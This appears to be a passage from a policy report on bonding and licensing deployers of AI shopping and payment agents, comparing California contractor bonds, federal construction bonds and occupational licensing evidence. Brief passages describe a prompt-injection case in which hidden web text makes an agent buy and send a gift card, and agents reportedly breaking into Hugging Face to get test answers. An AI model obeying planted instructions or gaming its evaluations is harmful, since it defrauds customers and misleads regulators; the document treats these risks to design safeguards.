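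6. Claimants must write to the surety within one year of the purchase, and the surety must accept or reject each claim within 60 days. If valid claims exceed the bond limit, the surety will pay every claimant the same share.

The bond includes the clause on liability caps because a surety can use the bonded business's defences. If a deployer with an ordinary bond capped its liability as tightly as OpenAI's consumer terms do, the surety could argue that it owed no more than the deployer. A statute that overrode the cap would be safer than a clause in the bond.

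The signed records of Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) could supply much of the evidence. The "checkout mandate" proves to the merchant that the agent may make the purchase. *AP2 Mandates*, part of the UCP shopping standard, pairs this with a payment mandate that protects the customer's funds. PayPal describes an earlier version in which the user could approve a budget, product categories and timing, and leave the agent to buy later.

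The obligee could also be a federal agency. DLA Piper (2026), a law firm, describes a draft US bill that would make providers of agents register with the Federal Trade Commission and keep real-time records for their users. The commission could hold the bonds, and claimants could use the records as evidence. Someone would still have to settle disagreements, and *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends naming arbitrators and standards of evidence in advance, though it notes that this process works only at human speed. Collateral held in software might pay out faster. *Quantifying Trust* (Hua, Peng and colleagues, 2026) compares it with construction performance bonds as a way to secure an agent's work.

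The hypothetical bond works best when an order is clearly unauthorised. Suppose the customer approved two concert tickets at up to $400 each and the agent pays $450 each. The signed record and the receipt prove the breach, and the loss is $100. The customer may be unable to cancel the order. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) explains that a seller can hold a person to a deal if that person gave the seller reason to think the agent had authority. If the customer's bank takes the $100 back from the merchant, the merchant can claim on the bond instead of the customer. A merchant that saw the $400 limit and charged $450 anyway would have a much weaker claim, which the bond should probably exclude.

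The bond does not cover a bad purchase within the customer's limits. If the customer approves any Miami hotel for up to $300 a night, and the agent books a noisy one for $290 when a better one costs $200, the agent has kept the promise. The bond could instead guarantee "reasonable skill" in choosing, but the surety would then have to judge hotels, which would make claims slower and the bond more expensive. The narrower promise also has a weakness, because the deployer designs the approval screen and could ask customers to approve any product from any seller for up to $1,000. Hardly any purchase would then breach the bond. AP2 does not solve this problem, because the agent drafts the mandate after working out what the user wants, and the protocol does not specify how it should do so. A customer who signs without reading may approve the agent's mistake. The obligee would therefore need rules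 on how broad an approval can be and how clearly the deployer must present it.

If a third party's hidden instructions mislead the agent, whether the bond pays depends on what the customer approved. Suppose a customer approves running shoes for up to $150, but invisible text on a web page makes the agent buy a $300 gift card and send the code to a stranger. The purchase falls outside the record, so the customer can recover $300 from the bond even if the deployer took every reasonable precaution. The deployer must then repay the surety and try to find the fraudster. If the hidden text instead sends the agent to a fake shop selling $120 shoes, and the customer had allowed any seller, the purchase is within the limits and the bond pays nothing.

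A bond that guaranteed only compliance with the law, as California's builders' bond does, would pay in either case only if the deployer had broken a legal duty. A bond that guarantees the result makes claims easier to prove, but also makes the deployer liable for attacks it may be unable to prevent. A surety might refuse to issue such a bond or ask for full collateral. Liability insurance that covered such attacks would suit a careful deployer better, because the deployer would not have to repay the insurer.

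### One fault, 1,000 customers

Suppose a faulty update makes the agent overcharge 1,000 customers by $500 each. They lose $500,000 in total, but the bond limit is $100,000, so each receives $100. Each can still claim the other $400 from the deployer, but the surety will also be trying to recover its $100,000 from that company. If the fault affected 10,000 customers, each would receive $10 from the bond.

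If the same losses were spread over ten years, with 100 victims and $50,000 in claims each year, the bond could pay everyone in full, provided the deployer repaid the surety and restored the bond each time. A builder's faulty work usually harms one customer at a time, but a deployer can send the same faulty update to all its customers in an afternoon.

Equal shares also delay payment, because the surety cannot calculate them until it knows how many people will claim. Under the one-year deadline, the first victim might wait more than a year for $100. A shorter deadline would speed up payment but exclude people who noticed the overcharge late. If the surety paid claims in the order they arrived, the first 200 customers to claim would recover everything and the other 800 nothing. A $500,000 bond would pay all 1,000 in full, but before issuing one that large, a surety would probably examine the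 deployer as closely as it examines a builder before a large contract.

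## What bonding has achieved in construction

Builders on US federal projects have needed bonds since the 1930s, and licensed builders in California have needed them since 1964. Sureties have paid modest sums on about 1,300 claims a year under California's licence bonds, which they issue without checking whether the builder does good work. They check a builder much more thoroughly before guaranteeing a large public contract. This screening probably keeps some weak builders off public projects, but it also excludes some small firms, and the claim that it prevents defaults comes mainly from the industry that sells the bonds.

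### How California chose its bond limit

The Contractors State License Board (CSLB) studied its bond in 2020 because legislators suspected that the $15,000 limit was too low. The limit had started at $1,000 and legislators had raised it six times, but the increases after 1972 did little more than make up for inflation.

| In force from | Bond limit | Value in 2020 dollars |
|---|---|---|
| 1964 | $1,000 | $8,384 |
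| 1972 | $2,500 | $15,545 |
| 1980 | $5,000 | $15,772 |
| 1994 | $7,500 | $13,154 |
| 2004 | $10,000 | $13,760 |
| 2007 | $12,500 | $15,670 |
| 2016 | $15,000 | $16,244 |

Inflation reduced the value of each limit until the next increase. The $5,000 bond requirement set in 1980 stayed the same for 14 years, and by the end it was worth only about $8,800 in 2020 dollars.

The board found no formula behind these figures. Its 2001 study suggested raising the limit as far as possible without making sureties underwrite each bond thoroughly. Underwriting is how a surety assesses an applicant to decide whether to accept them and what to charge. In 2020 the board recommended $25,000, which sureties had said they could handle without closer checks. The new limit took effect on 1 January 2023, according to CSLB's *Reminder about Bond Increase as of January 1, 2023*. The limit therefore depends mainly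 on how much sureties will guarantee without thorough underwriting, and only loosely on how much builders' customers lose.

### What claimants received

Between September 2017 and September 2020, sureties reported an average of 1,315 paid claims a year to the Contractors State License Board. The average payment was $7,737, so the bonds paid out about $10 million a year. The board opens about 16,000 complaints a year from people who hired a contractor, or roughly 12 for every paid claim. Some of these complaints were no doubt unfounded, and others probably concerned unlicensed builders, who have no bond.

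Nearly a fifth of the paid claims, 252 a year, reached the $15,000 limit. The board also found that 48.9% of residential customers' complaints from 2015 to 2020 concerned contracts worth more than $15,000, and about 36% concerned contracts worth more than $25,000, the present limit. A contract's price is only a rough guide to the customer's loss, because a bad $40,000 roof may need a $3,000 repair or a complete replacement. Restitution orders measure the loss more directly. They averaged $36,318 in cases where the board sought to suspend or revoke a licence in the first half of 2020. A $15,000 bond could cover 41% of that and a $25,000 bond 69%, though these were presumably among the worst cases.

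In 2002 a state-appointed monitor cited estimates that California consumers lost $60 million to $100 million a year to bad builders. About 15 years later, builders' bonds were paying out at most about a sixth of that a year, and a smaller share still after adjusting for inflation.

Customers seem to recover more money by other routes than from bonds. CSLB reported $64.1 million in restitution to consumers in the 2023–24 financial year and $30 million the following year. Even the lower total is about three times what the bonds paid, though both totals may include some bond payments and come from later years than the claims data. The board can take away a builder's licence, which gives builders who want to stay in business a reason to settle.

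California also limits customers' losses by restricting advance payments. A builder may not take a deposit of more than $1,000 or 10% of a home-improvement contract, whichever is less, and may not charge for work before doing it. If a builder disappears the day after signing a $60,000 contract, the customer loses at most $1,000. A similar limit could protect customers whose money a deployer holds, whether or not the deployer had a bond.

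### What the bonds cost

According to the Contractors State License Board, a $15,000 bond cost from $85 a year for a builder with good credit to about $1,300 for one with bad credit. One seller offered bonds to all new applicants for $140 without a credit check. Past claims also raise the price, which gives builders some reason to avoid new ones. But a few hundred dollars a year is a weak incentive for a builder who charges $75,000 to remodel a kitchen.

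The board misread the loss ratio of about 20% in its study as the share of bonds that paid out, when it is the share of premiums paid out in claims. In the board's example, a surety with 200 bonds pays the full $15,000 on 40 of them and loses $600,000. That surety would collect only $260,000 in premiums even if all 200 builders paid the top rate of $1,300.

The number of licences also shows that it is wrong to read the figures as a fifth of bonds paying out each year. CSLB's *2024 Draft Sunset Report* (2023) puts the number at about 284,300, so that rate would have produced roughly 57,000 claims instead of 1,315. The true share is about 0.5% of licences. The count includes inactive licences, but the share would still be below 1% if only half of all licence holders had bonds.

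Claims could plausibly have been 20% of premiums. At that rate, $10 million in claims would mean builders paid about $51 million a year in premiums, or $180 per licence, which is close to what the board says builders with good credit pay. The 20% figure comes from a single conversation with people in the industry, and the 2001 study gave 27% without a source. If either figure is roughly right, claimants received between a fifth and just over a quarter of what builders paid in premiums. Builders also owed the sureties repayment of those claims.

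Raising the limit to $25,000 may have been poor value too. Industry contacts guessed that it would add $100 to $200 to a typical yearly premium. If half of the licence holders had bonds and each paid $100 more, they would pay about $14 million more a year in total. The 252 claimants a year who had reached the old limit would together gain at most $2.5 million a year. The higher limit may also attract claims from homeowners who had not thought $15,000 worth pursuing, but it would take many such claims to close the gap. In 1993 a contractors' association similarly complained that a $2,500 increase would give sureties another $6.5 million of "pure profit".

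Homeowners get most of any benefit from the bond. The statute, as reproduced by FindLaw, reserves $17,500 of the $25,000 for them, so that unpaid workers and other claimants cannot exhaust the bond first.

### What the surety leaves to others

Sureties issue California's licence bonds almost automatically. The Contractors State License Board argues that it does a kind of underwriting for them when it decides who gets a licence, but some companies evade this check in a way that a surety relying on the licence would miss. Every licensed company needs a qualified person to supervise its work, and some pay such a person only for the use of their name. Between January 2018 and late 2020 the board took 317 legal actions over qualified people who had failed to supervise.

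Other states vary the limit with the business. Nevada requires from $1,000 to $500,000, depending on the applicant's finances, and Arizona from $2,500 to $100,000, depending on the type and volume of work. A surety has more reason to examine a builder when it could lose $500,000 than when it could lose $25,000.

Until 2016, California required builders to show $2,500 in working capital, a very small minimum-asset requirement. The licensing board said the information was basically unverifiable, and the state's monitor had warned that the rule might make customers think the board had checked a builder's solvency. The legislature dropped the rule and raised the bond limit by $2,500 instead.

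Builders could put $15,000 in a bank and file a certificate of deposit with the Contractors State License Board in place of a bond. Customers who made claims often found that the builder had withdrawn the money or that the account no longer existed. A 2018 law ended this option but still lets a builder give the state a cashier's check. The money is safer with the state, but claimants may find it harder to reach because the board can pay from a check only under a court order. The customer has to sue both the builder and the board's registrar, whereas a surety can settle without a lawsuit. Only 28 applicants had chosen the cashier's check by autumn 2020.

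### Whether the licence bond keeps builders out

When the Contractors State License Board asked licensed builders whether the cost of a bond prevents people from joining the industry, 85% of the 4,132 who answered said no. But the bond had not kept these builders out, and some of them would gain from having fewer competitors. The response rate was also low, since the board had emailed about 124,000 addresses.

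The prices are better evidence. A newcomer can buy the bond for $140, which probably stops few people who could otherwise start a building business. People without a credit history or a social security number have more trouble getting one, and may have to pay more, find a guarantor or hand over the bond's full amount in cash. The board worried that a bond limit high enough to require underwriting would push newcomers and builders with poor credit out of the market or into unlicensed work.

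### Bonds on public contracts

The Miller Act, a federal law of 1935, requires much larger bonds. The main builder on a federal construction project must provide a performance bond and a payment bond. Subcontractors need the payment bond because they can place a legal claim on a private building but not on a public one. The Act applied to contracts above $150,000 when NASBP, the trade association of agents who sell surety bonds, published *Exempt the Miller Act from periodic threshold increases*. Most state and local governments have similar requirements.

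The documents a surety requests for such a bond include three years of financial statements, bank loan agreements, a report on work in progress, the owners' personal finances and letters of recommendation (NASBP, 2024). In *Small Business* (GAO, 1995), the US Congress's audit office reported on a survey of 12,000 construction firms, nearly all of them small. Sureties had refused a bond to nearly one in five of the firms that obtained bonds between 1990 and 1993, and had required collateral from about one in four. The refusal figure leaves out firms that applied and never got a bond, so it probably understates how often sureties refuse.

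On many of the smallest federal jobs that need a bond, the surety may judge little more than the builder's credit, much as it does for a California licence. *Level the playing field with the SBA's surety bond guarantee*, an article in the trade magazine Construction Business Owner, describes bonds for single jobs of up to about $350,000 as relatively easy to get with an acceptable credit score. That amount is more than twice the $150,000 threshold above which federal jobs need a bond.

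### Whether bonded builders default less

NASBP argues that sureties ensure that only qualified builders bid for federal work, and that bonds typically add just 1% to 3% to a project's cost. AGC's *Miller Act*, from a builders' trade association, similarly treats a surety's approval as proof that a builder can do the job. Both groups have an interest in bond requirements, since NASBP's members earn their living from bonds, and builders who already qualify for them face less competition when the government requires bonds. NASBP's case for the Miller Act does not compare default rates on bonded and unbonded contracts.

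Even that comparison would be hard to interpret. Sureties choose financially strong builders, who would probably default less often anyway. A low default rate among them might show that sureties choose well, but not that bonds make builders more careful. Choosing well is still useful to a government that would otherwise hire the cheapest bidder. But the Transportation Research Board (2019) notes that many states also use prequalification, in which the agency assesses builders before they may bid, because bonds and licences both have limits as checks. The surety's assessment is less useful if the agency has already examined the builder.

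The bond's value as compensation is easier to see. In the Malibu case described earlier, the surety could still pay after the builder had gone out of business. Whether this is worth the premium depends on how often builders default and who would otherwise bear the loss. Suppose a performance bond on a $1 million project costs the agency $20,000, and a default without the bond would add $300,000 to the agency's costs. Leaving aside any benefit from the surety's checks on builders, the bond saves the agency money on average only if builders would default on more than one project in 15. A federal agency with hundreds of projects could bear those losses itself. The case for payment bonds seems stronger, because a subcontractor that the builder owes $80,000 may not survive without the money.

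### Who loses access to public work

Surveys of firms already doing public work can understate how much bonding keeps others out. WSDOT's *Washington State Contracting* (2023), a study for the state's transport department, found that 70% of the firms that had worked for the department had met no barrier from its bonding, insurance and payment rules, and only 13% named bonding as a barrier. Among firms that had bid without ever winning work, 35% called bonding the biggest barrier. This group was small, since 92% of all respondents had worked for the department, and losing bidders may blame bonding for losses that had other causes. But the gap suggests that California, by asking only licensed builders, missed builders that bonding had kept out.

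GAO's survey also found that minority-owned firms were more likely than others to be refused a bond, to have to post collateral and to lose a chance to bid because the bond took too long. These firms were also smaller on average and had about six years less experience, which a surety would consider whoever owned the firm. GAO did not try to separate the effect of ownership from the effects of size and experience. It found no difference between the fees paid by minority-owned firms and those paid by other firms.

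In 2010 the Miller Act threshold rose from $100,000 to $150,000, so contracts between those amounts no longer needed a bond. *Barriers to Entry For Women-and Minority-Owned Businesses in Government Contracting* (Mendoza Lopez, 2024) found that the change increased participation by women- and minority-owned businesses in these contracts, and that the effect was larger for small firms. The study looks at contracts, so it is stronger evidence than the surveys, whose main weakness is their reliance on opinions.

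It also contradicts the sureties' trade association, the Surety & Fidelity Association of America (SFAA), which argues that raising the threshold does not give small businesses more opportunities to work for the government. Mendoza Lopez's evidence is better than SFAA's assertion on that point. But the 2010 change affected only small contracts, so it is weak evidence of what would happen if the government dropped bonds on a $10 million project. A rise in participation also doesn't show whether the new firms finished their work and paid their subcontractors. The evidence therefore doesn't answer SFAA's other objection, that subcontractors, many of them small businesses too, lose protection when the threshold rises.

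NASBP cite an SFAA estimate that each further $50,000 rise in the threshold would remove the bond requirement from about 1,700 contracts a year, worth $300 million in total. That is at most 0.3% of federal construction spending, which Hawkins's *(In)equitable Subrogation* puts at more than $100 billion a year. Exempting the smallest contracts therefore gives up little of the government's protection, and those are the contracts a new firm is most likely to win first. For the same reason, a bond requirement for deployers could exempt those that handle only small sums.

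Some agencies have already relaxed their rules. According to the National Academies, the Federal Transit Administration discourages what it calls "unnecessary bonding" because such bonding raises costs and restricts competition, particularly from disadvantaged businesses. According to MRSC's *Guarantees, Bonds, and Retainage*, a guide for Washington State's local governments, a builder there on a contract of up to $150,000 can ask the agency to waive the bonds and instead hold back 10% of the price until at least 30 days after accepting the finished work.

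The builder does not need a surety's approval for this, because the security comes out of what it earns on the job. But 10% is much less than the full price that a performance bond usually guarantees, and a small firm may need the cash. Subcontractors told WSDOT that they sometimes waited up to six months for money held back by main contractors, and that one case had taken two years. Mendoza Lopez suggests that payment practices may partly explain why women- and minority-owned firms win a larger share of federally funded road contracts in California than of state-funded ones.

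### Government guarantees for small builders

The US Small Business Administration (SBA) also helps small builders get bonds. Its surety bond guarantee programme covers part of a surety's loss if a small builder defaults, which makes sureties more willing to accept firms they might otherwise refuse. About one in ten of the recently bonded firms in GAO's survey had used a federal, state or local assistance programme. These firms tended to be smaller than the others, and sureties were more likely to have refused them before.

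The programme can help a new firm grow quickly. Tekton Construction, a veteran-owned firm founded in 2023, won a 2026 SBA award. It had struggled to get bonds, but with the agency's support, the total value of bonds it could obtain rose from nothing to $1.45 million in its first year of bonded work. Award winners are not typical, though, and the cost to taxpayers depends on how many of the other firms default.

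Congress has argued over how large the guaranteed bonds should be. The limit was $2 million from 2000, apart from a temporary rise to $5 million in 2009 and 2010. A law for the 2013 financial year raised it again. The Congressional Research Service (2015) reports that supporters of a higher limit wanted small businesses to be able to compete for larger contracts, while opponents worried about the larger sums involved.

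A guarantee also weakens the surety's reason to check the builder. Suppose a $5,000 inspection would cut the chance of a $200,000 loss by four percentage points. Without a guarantee, the inspection saves the surety $8,000 on average, which is more than its price. If the SBA covers 80% of the loss, the inspection saves the surety only $1,600, and the surety will skip it unless the SBA requires it. The builder still has to repay what the surety spends, so the guarantee does little to change the builder's incentives. A government that guaranteed bonds for small deployers would face the same problem, and would have to set and enforce standards for checking their agents.

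## What licensing does to quality, prices and entry

A government can also check deployers itself by requiring them to hold a licence. In most trades that economists have studied, stricter licensing has raised prices and kept some providers out without any improvement that customers noticed. The clearest exception is American midwifery in the early twentieth century, where licensing saved lives. Licensing deployers is most likely to help where an agent can do grave harm that nobody outside the company can foresee, and where the regulator retests the agent after it changes.

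### Registration, certification and licensing

Registration requires a business to give a public agency its name and address, and sometimes its qualifications, before it starts work. The agency may also ask for a fee or a bond. Registration excludes almost no businesses, but it can help a victim find out whom to sue. The draft US bill described earlier would mainly require providers of agents to register in this way with the Federal Trade Commission.

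Certification lets anyone do the work but reserves a title for those who meet a standard. Licensing makes it illegal to do the work without permission. Florida's interior designers need a "licence", but this is in effect certification, because people without one often sell similar services under titles such as "interior decorator" (Farronato, Fradkin and colleagues, 2020, *Consumer Protection in an Online World*). A licence can also cover only part of a trade. At the time of that study, general contractors in California needed one only for jobs over $500.

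### What each part of a licence does

A licence usually combines an entry test, rules of conduct, a system for handling complaints, and a power to revoke it. These parts reduce harm in different ways, and a government could adopt some without the others.

An entry test keeps out applicants who fail it and makes others study. It reduces harm only if those who fail would have done worse work than those who pass. It does nothing to keep successful applicants careful afterwards.

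Conduct rules apply every day a business operates, so California's $1,000 limit on deposits protects a homeowner even from a dishonest builder who passed every exam. A licence could require deployers to adopt the cap on altered records from the earlier example. The company with $200,000 in assets had no financial reason to adopt that cap, but a rule would give it a reason if somebody checked compliance.

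Complaints help the regulator decide where to look, and they can also get victims their money back. The California builders' figures suggest that complaints may help customers more than the bond does. But victims can complain only after the harm has happened, and only if they know whose agent was responsible.

The power to revoke a licence helps the regulator enforce the other requirements, and it gives owners more to lose. In the example, the check on the agent's riskier actions paid for itself only if the company had $400,000 at stake. The company has $200,000. If losing the licence would bar the owners from the trade and cost them another $200,000 in earnings that they couldn't replace elsewhere, the total would reach the threshold. If the regulator revoked the licence after only half of all accidents, the ban would have to cost the owners $400,000.

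Owners lose a lot from a ban only if the trade is unusually profitable, and keeping competitors out is one way to make it so. Some of a licence's deterrent effect may therefore come from the same restriction on entry that raises prices.

### Why a minimum standard might help

The standard economic case for licensing comes from Leland's *Quacks, Lemons, and Licensing* (1979). Customers who can't tell good providers from bad ones pay everyone the same price, based on average quality. If that price is too low for the good providers, they leave and average quality falls. A minimum standard can stop this by excluding the worst providers.

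Suppose 100 careful and 100 careless deployers could each serve one customer. The careful service is worth $100 to a customer and costs $75 to provide, while the careless one is worth $40 and costs $20. Customers who can't tell them apart will pay at most the average value, $70, so the careful deployers lose money and leave. Only the careless ones remain, creating a total gain of $2,000. A licence that admitted only careful deployers would raise the gain to $2,500.

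The result depends on the numbers assumed. If the careful service cost $85, the licence would reduce the total gain to $1,500, because it would ban a cheap service that customers wanted. A certificate that customers noticed would produce a larger gain than the licence in both cases, because careful deployers could charge $100 and careless ones could still sell for $40.

| Rule | Careful service costs $75 | Careful service costs $85 | Careful service costs $75, and each careless deployer does $30 of harm to strangers |
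|---|---|---|---|
| None | $2,000 | $2,000 | –$1,000 |
| Licence | $2,500 | $1,500 | $2,500 |
| Certificate that customers notice | $4,500 | $3,500 | $1,500 |

According to the blog Healthcare Economist, Leland accepted that certification would probably be better than licensing even where licensing helps. That may not hold for agents, for the reason shown in the last column. If careless deployers harm strangers and never pay for the harm, certification lets them stay in business, because their customers have no reason to pay more for a stranger's safety.

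Leland also warned that a profession that sets its own standards is likely to set them too high. Existing members gain when fewer people can join, and licensing laws commonly exempt them from new requirements. The largest deployers and developers would have the same incentive if they wrote the test for agents.

In a working paper for the US Federal Trade Commission, Metzger re-examined the model and agreed that hidden quality can drive good providers out of any such market. But he found that licensing is no longer always desirable under a different assumption about suppliers' costs, so the theory alone isn't enough to decide whether to license a particular trade.

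### Home repairs booked online

Farronato and colleagues studied a large US website on which customers describe a job and professionals reply with quotes. Professionals could upload proof of a licence, and customers saw a badge once the website had verified it, typically about six days later. The researchers compared bids from before and after the badge appeared and found that it made no detectable difference to a professional's chance of winning the job. About 7% of all bids succeeded, and a professional's first review raised the chance of success by 2.8 percentage points.

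They also surveyed 5,219 people who had recently hired someone for work on their home. Fewer than 1% named licensing among their top three reasons for choosing a professional. 61% were sure that the person had a licence, but about half of those found out only when they signed the contract. These findings weaken the case for certification more than the case for licensing. Certification works only if customers look for the certificate, whereas customers may ignore licences because they trust the law to keep bad providers out. More than half of the respondents supported licensing rules.

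The researchers therefore also compared strict and lenient rules across states, using more than 900,000 requests. They scored each state's rules for each occupation by fees, exams, minimum age, education and experience. A pest controller in Oregon, who must be at least 18, pay $206 and pass two exams, faces rules of about average strictness. A plumber in Rhode Island, who must be at least 22, pay $737, pass two exams and have five years' experience, faces rules one standard deviation stricter.

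An increase of that size was associated with 2.2% fewer quotes and a 3.2% higher final price. For jobs likely to cost over $1,000, the estimated price increase was about 21%, though imprecise. Customers were no more likely to leave a five-star review or to use the website again. The published version, by Farronato, Fradkin and colleagues (2024), reaches the same conclusions.

These results are good evidence about ordinary home repairs, with two limits. The researchers left out states that had no statewide rules for an occupation, so they compared stricter licensing with looser licensing, not with none. And reviews record what a customer can see soon after the job. A roofer who ignores basic safety measures may get five stars, and the homeowner may discover the problem years later. The failures that matter most for agents are very rare but costly mistakes and harm to people other than the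 customer, and the researchers say they could have missed both.

Evidence from another online marketplace suggests that licensing makes providers harder to find. Using 21 million observations, Blair and Fisher found in *Does Occupational Licensing Reduce Value Creation on Digital Platforms?* that licensing made providers less likely to accept customers' requests. In one of their tests, reported in Marginal Revolution's *Does Angi Recommend Occupational Licensing?* (2023), customers in New Jersey found it harder to get a pool contractor than customers in other states did after New Jersey decided to license the trade.

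### The effect across whole occupations

*A Welfare Analysis of Occupational Licensing in U.S. States* (Kleiner and Soltas, 2022) used a national survey of workers to estimate how many people licensing keeps out of an occupation altogether, which data from one website can't show. It compared occupations that some states license and others don't. Minnesota licenses dental assistants, for example, but neighbouring Wisconsin does not. Moving an occupation from no licensing to full licensing raised wages by 15% and reduced employment by 29%.

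Customers valued the licensed work more, which offset about 80% of the price increase. Workers lost more than customers did, because their higher wages covered only about 60% of the cost of the required training. Overall, licensing reduced the value of trade in the occupation's services by about 12%.

Kleiner and Soltas find a larger benefit for customers than the website data suggest. But they infer quality from spending on an occupation's services rather than measuring it directly, so some of the benefit could be trust that the quality of the work doesn't justify.

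Kleiner and Soltas's figures also come only from occupations that some states license and others don't. When they extend the pattern to occupations that every state licenses, such as medicine, they estimate that a licence raises what customers will pay by 50%, enough to make licensing worthwhile. For occupations that no state licenses, the same method gives no increase. These estimates go beyond the data, but they fit the idea that licensing suits the most dangerous work. They also assume that providers don't harm outsiders and that customers don't misjudge the value of training, and they acknowledge that either problem could justify a licence. Both problems are likely with agents, so the 12% loss is a poor forecast of the effect of licensing deployers.

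US data for 1992 to 2007 show no systematic link between licensing electricians and their injuries or deaths, though wages were about 12% higher under local licences than under state rules alone. The data don't show whether licensed electricians caused fewer fires in customers' homes, a closer parallel to the harm that licensing AI deployers would aim to prevent.

### Midwives

In the early twentieth century most American women gave birth at home, with one doctor or midwife in charge. A bad midwife could therefore do great harm, and a researcher could link her work to the outcome of a birth more easily than in a modern hospital. *Occupational Licensing and Maternal Health* (Anderson, Brown and colleagues, 2020) uses differences in when states introduced licensing for midwives, which 22 states required at some point between 1900 and 1940.

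The midwife licence reduced maternal deaths by 7% to 8%, or about 45 to 50 fewer deaths per 100,000 live births at the period's average rate of 648. Midwives attended roughly 40% of births before the First World War, so the fall among their patients may have been about 18%. Tetanus deaths and deaths from infections unrelated to childbirth did not fall in the same way, so a general improvement in hygiene is less likely to explain the result.

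The rules varied a good deal between states, and comparing them suggests that a hard entry test was not necessary to reduce maternal deaths. In eight of the states studied, a midwife could get a licence after basic instruction from a nurse or a health officer, and maternal deaths still fell by about 5%. States that required an exam did no better. States that required a diploma from a midwifery school may have done better, but the difference could be chance.

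Much of the instruction was on rules of conduct, such as washing hands, avoiding forceps and calling a doctor when something went wrong. Deaths from childbed fever, an infection that clean hands can prevent, fell by about 8%. Enforcement may have mattered too. By many accounts cities enforced the laws more strictly, and New York City could inspect a midwife's home and equipment at any time. Maternal deaths fell by about 9% in cities and by less than 4% in rural areas, where the drop could be due to chance.

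Doctors had pressed for these laws, and some wanted to abolish midwifery. Yet studies at the time found that mothers were more likely to die with a doctor than with a trained midwife. The laws saved lives even though the doctors who lobbied for them competed with midwives. Leland's warning about self-interested standards is a reason to examine a proposed licence closely, but it is not enough to reject one.

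Modern midwife licensing has had a different effect. Kiser studied births from 1989 to 2021 and found that home births rose by 20% to 30% when states began licensing midwives who weren't nurses. She found little evidence that the health of mothers or babies changed. The licence gave customers more choice, and a licence for deployers might do the same if merchants who now block all agents accepted orders from licensed ones.

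### Florida's roofers

Florida relaxed its licensing rules after Hurricane Frances in 2004. General contractors could repair roofs without hiring a licensed roofer, and builders from elsewhere could get a temporary licence if they brought an affidavit of competency from home. The state offered provisional licences again after Hurricane Katrina in 2005. In *Occupational Licensing and Asymmetric Information*, Skarbek (2008) argues that the change went well enough for Florida to make it permanent. Construction work increased, and the state found probable cause for only one complaint per $16 million of work.

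This is weak evidence. The hurricanes had torn off thousands of roofs, so construction would have grown under almost any rules, and Skarbek has no comparison group. His data, which cover all construction and not only roofing, also don't show that quality held up. Construction revenue grew by 35.5% from 2003 to 2005, while complaints with probable cause rose by 120% between roughly the same years. Shortages of materials and overbooked but honest builders could explain some of that increase, and these complaints rose by only 1.1% after the first year.

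*Restricting Reconstruction*, a chapter published by the free-market Mercatus Center, adds a comparison with Louisiana, which kept its restrictions on roofers, plumbers and electricians after Katrina, and argues that keeping them delayed rebuilding. That is plausible, since licensing limits how quickly new workers can arrive, but the damage also differed between the two states.

In 2004 Florida kept licensing, but it accepted affidavits from elsewhere as evidence of builders' competence and let licensed builders do more kinds of work. After Hurricane Ian in 2022, according to the trade magazine Building Enclosure, the state again let some licensed contractors do more kinds of work during the clean-up. But it made no exception for builders from other states, and contracting without a licence during an emergency was a felony. States that license deployers of AI agents could accept one another's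 test results, much as Florida accepted the affidavits, so that a small company would not have to take 50 tests.

### Which agents might need a licence

Poor midwifery could cause grave harm, and patients could hardly judge a midwife's skill in advance. Only some uses of agents meet both conditions. A shopper whose agent pays $31 for eggs can see the mistake and leave a bad review. Reviews are less help to the customers of a company whose agent controls their bank accounts, because the agent may pay 500 invoices correctly and then send the next payment to a fraudster. Strangers whose records the agent corrupts had no chance to check reviews beforehand.

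A licence could therefore cover agents that hold large sums of other people's money or can change other firms' systems, and exempt those that only make small purchases. California's licensing rules for builders similarly had a $500 threshold. The threshold for agents should probably depend on how much an agent could lose across all its customers at once, since one faulty update can cause many small errors that add up to a large loss.

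Licensing may also work only when the test measures the relevant skill. The midwife evidence supports this only weakly, because states with exams did no better than states with basic instruction, but regulators can test software in ways they could never test midwives.

### Testing the software itself

Wisconsin gave one midwife an exam with 12 questions. A regulator could test an agent directly, instead of asking its owner what it would do. The test could cover thousands of purchases or payments, repeat the same case with one detail changed, and include hidden instructions like those a fraudster might plant.

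A rare failure may not show up even in thousands of test runs. If an agent completes 3,000 independent runs without a mistake, the regulator can be 95% confident that it fails less than once in 1,000 runs. An agent that passed this test and placed 100,000 orders a month could still get nearly 100 of them wrong. The company in the earlier example had a 2% chance each year of corrupting another firm's records, which is one failure in 500,000 updates if its agent makes 10,000 updates a year. To show with the same confidence that an agent fails less often than that, the regulator would need about 1.5 million clean runs.

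Testing the precaution directly is much easier. The check in the example prevented three out of four accidents. The regulator could stage 1,000 dangerous updates and count how many the company stopped. A company with the check would stop about 750, with a margin of error of less than three percentage points, and a company without it would stop hardly any. This works only for dangers the regulator has thought of, and only if the company runs the check as carefully after the test as during it.

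Software can also cheat on tests. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were apparently looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test. A regulator would have to keep its test cases secret, change them often and run them on systems that neither the deployer nor the agent could alter. Even then, a developer could train its model on similar cases, which might raise the score without making the agent much safer in ordinary use.

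A bigger difficulty is that a test result can go out of date overnight. A builder who passed an exam last year is still the same person, but an agent can behave differently after the developer updates the model, the deployer gives it access to a payment account, or somebody rewrites a few lines of its instructions. The deployer may not know that the model has changed. A licence would therefore have to apply to a particular combination of model, tools and instructions, and require a new test when any of them changed in a way that could matter.

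Retesting an agent whenever it changes costs more per customer for a small deployer than for a large one. Suppose one round of tests costs $1,500 and the agent changes twice a month, for a total of $36,000 a year. A deployer with a million customers would pay less than four cents per customer, while one with 100 customers would pay $360 per customer. With an ordinary occupational licence, every worker must train, so the total cost rises with the number of workers. A licence for agents might therefore raise average prices very little and still drive out small deployers. The regulator could reduce the burden by providing the test free, or by letting a developer test common configurations once for all its customers, so that small deployers would need their own test only for what they had added.

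A test of the software also can't show whether anybody at the company reads the agent's warnings or answers complaints. For that, the regulator would need conduct rules and inspections, which seem to have produced much of the benefit of licensing in midwifery.

### Taking the licence away

Because agents are software, a regulator has options short of closing the business. The regulator could suspend one version of an agent and let the deployer go back to the previous one, or stop the agent from making payments above $500. Regulators may be more willing to use these powers than to revoke a licence, because revocation would cut off customers who rely on the service. But owners have less to lose from these milder penalties, so the regulator would still need the power to revoke the licence after serious or repeated failures.

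Revoking a licence works only if the regulator can recognise the deployer when it comes back. The same people can run the same agent through a new company, so the licence would have to name the people who control the business as well as the business.

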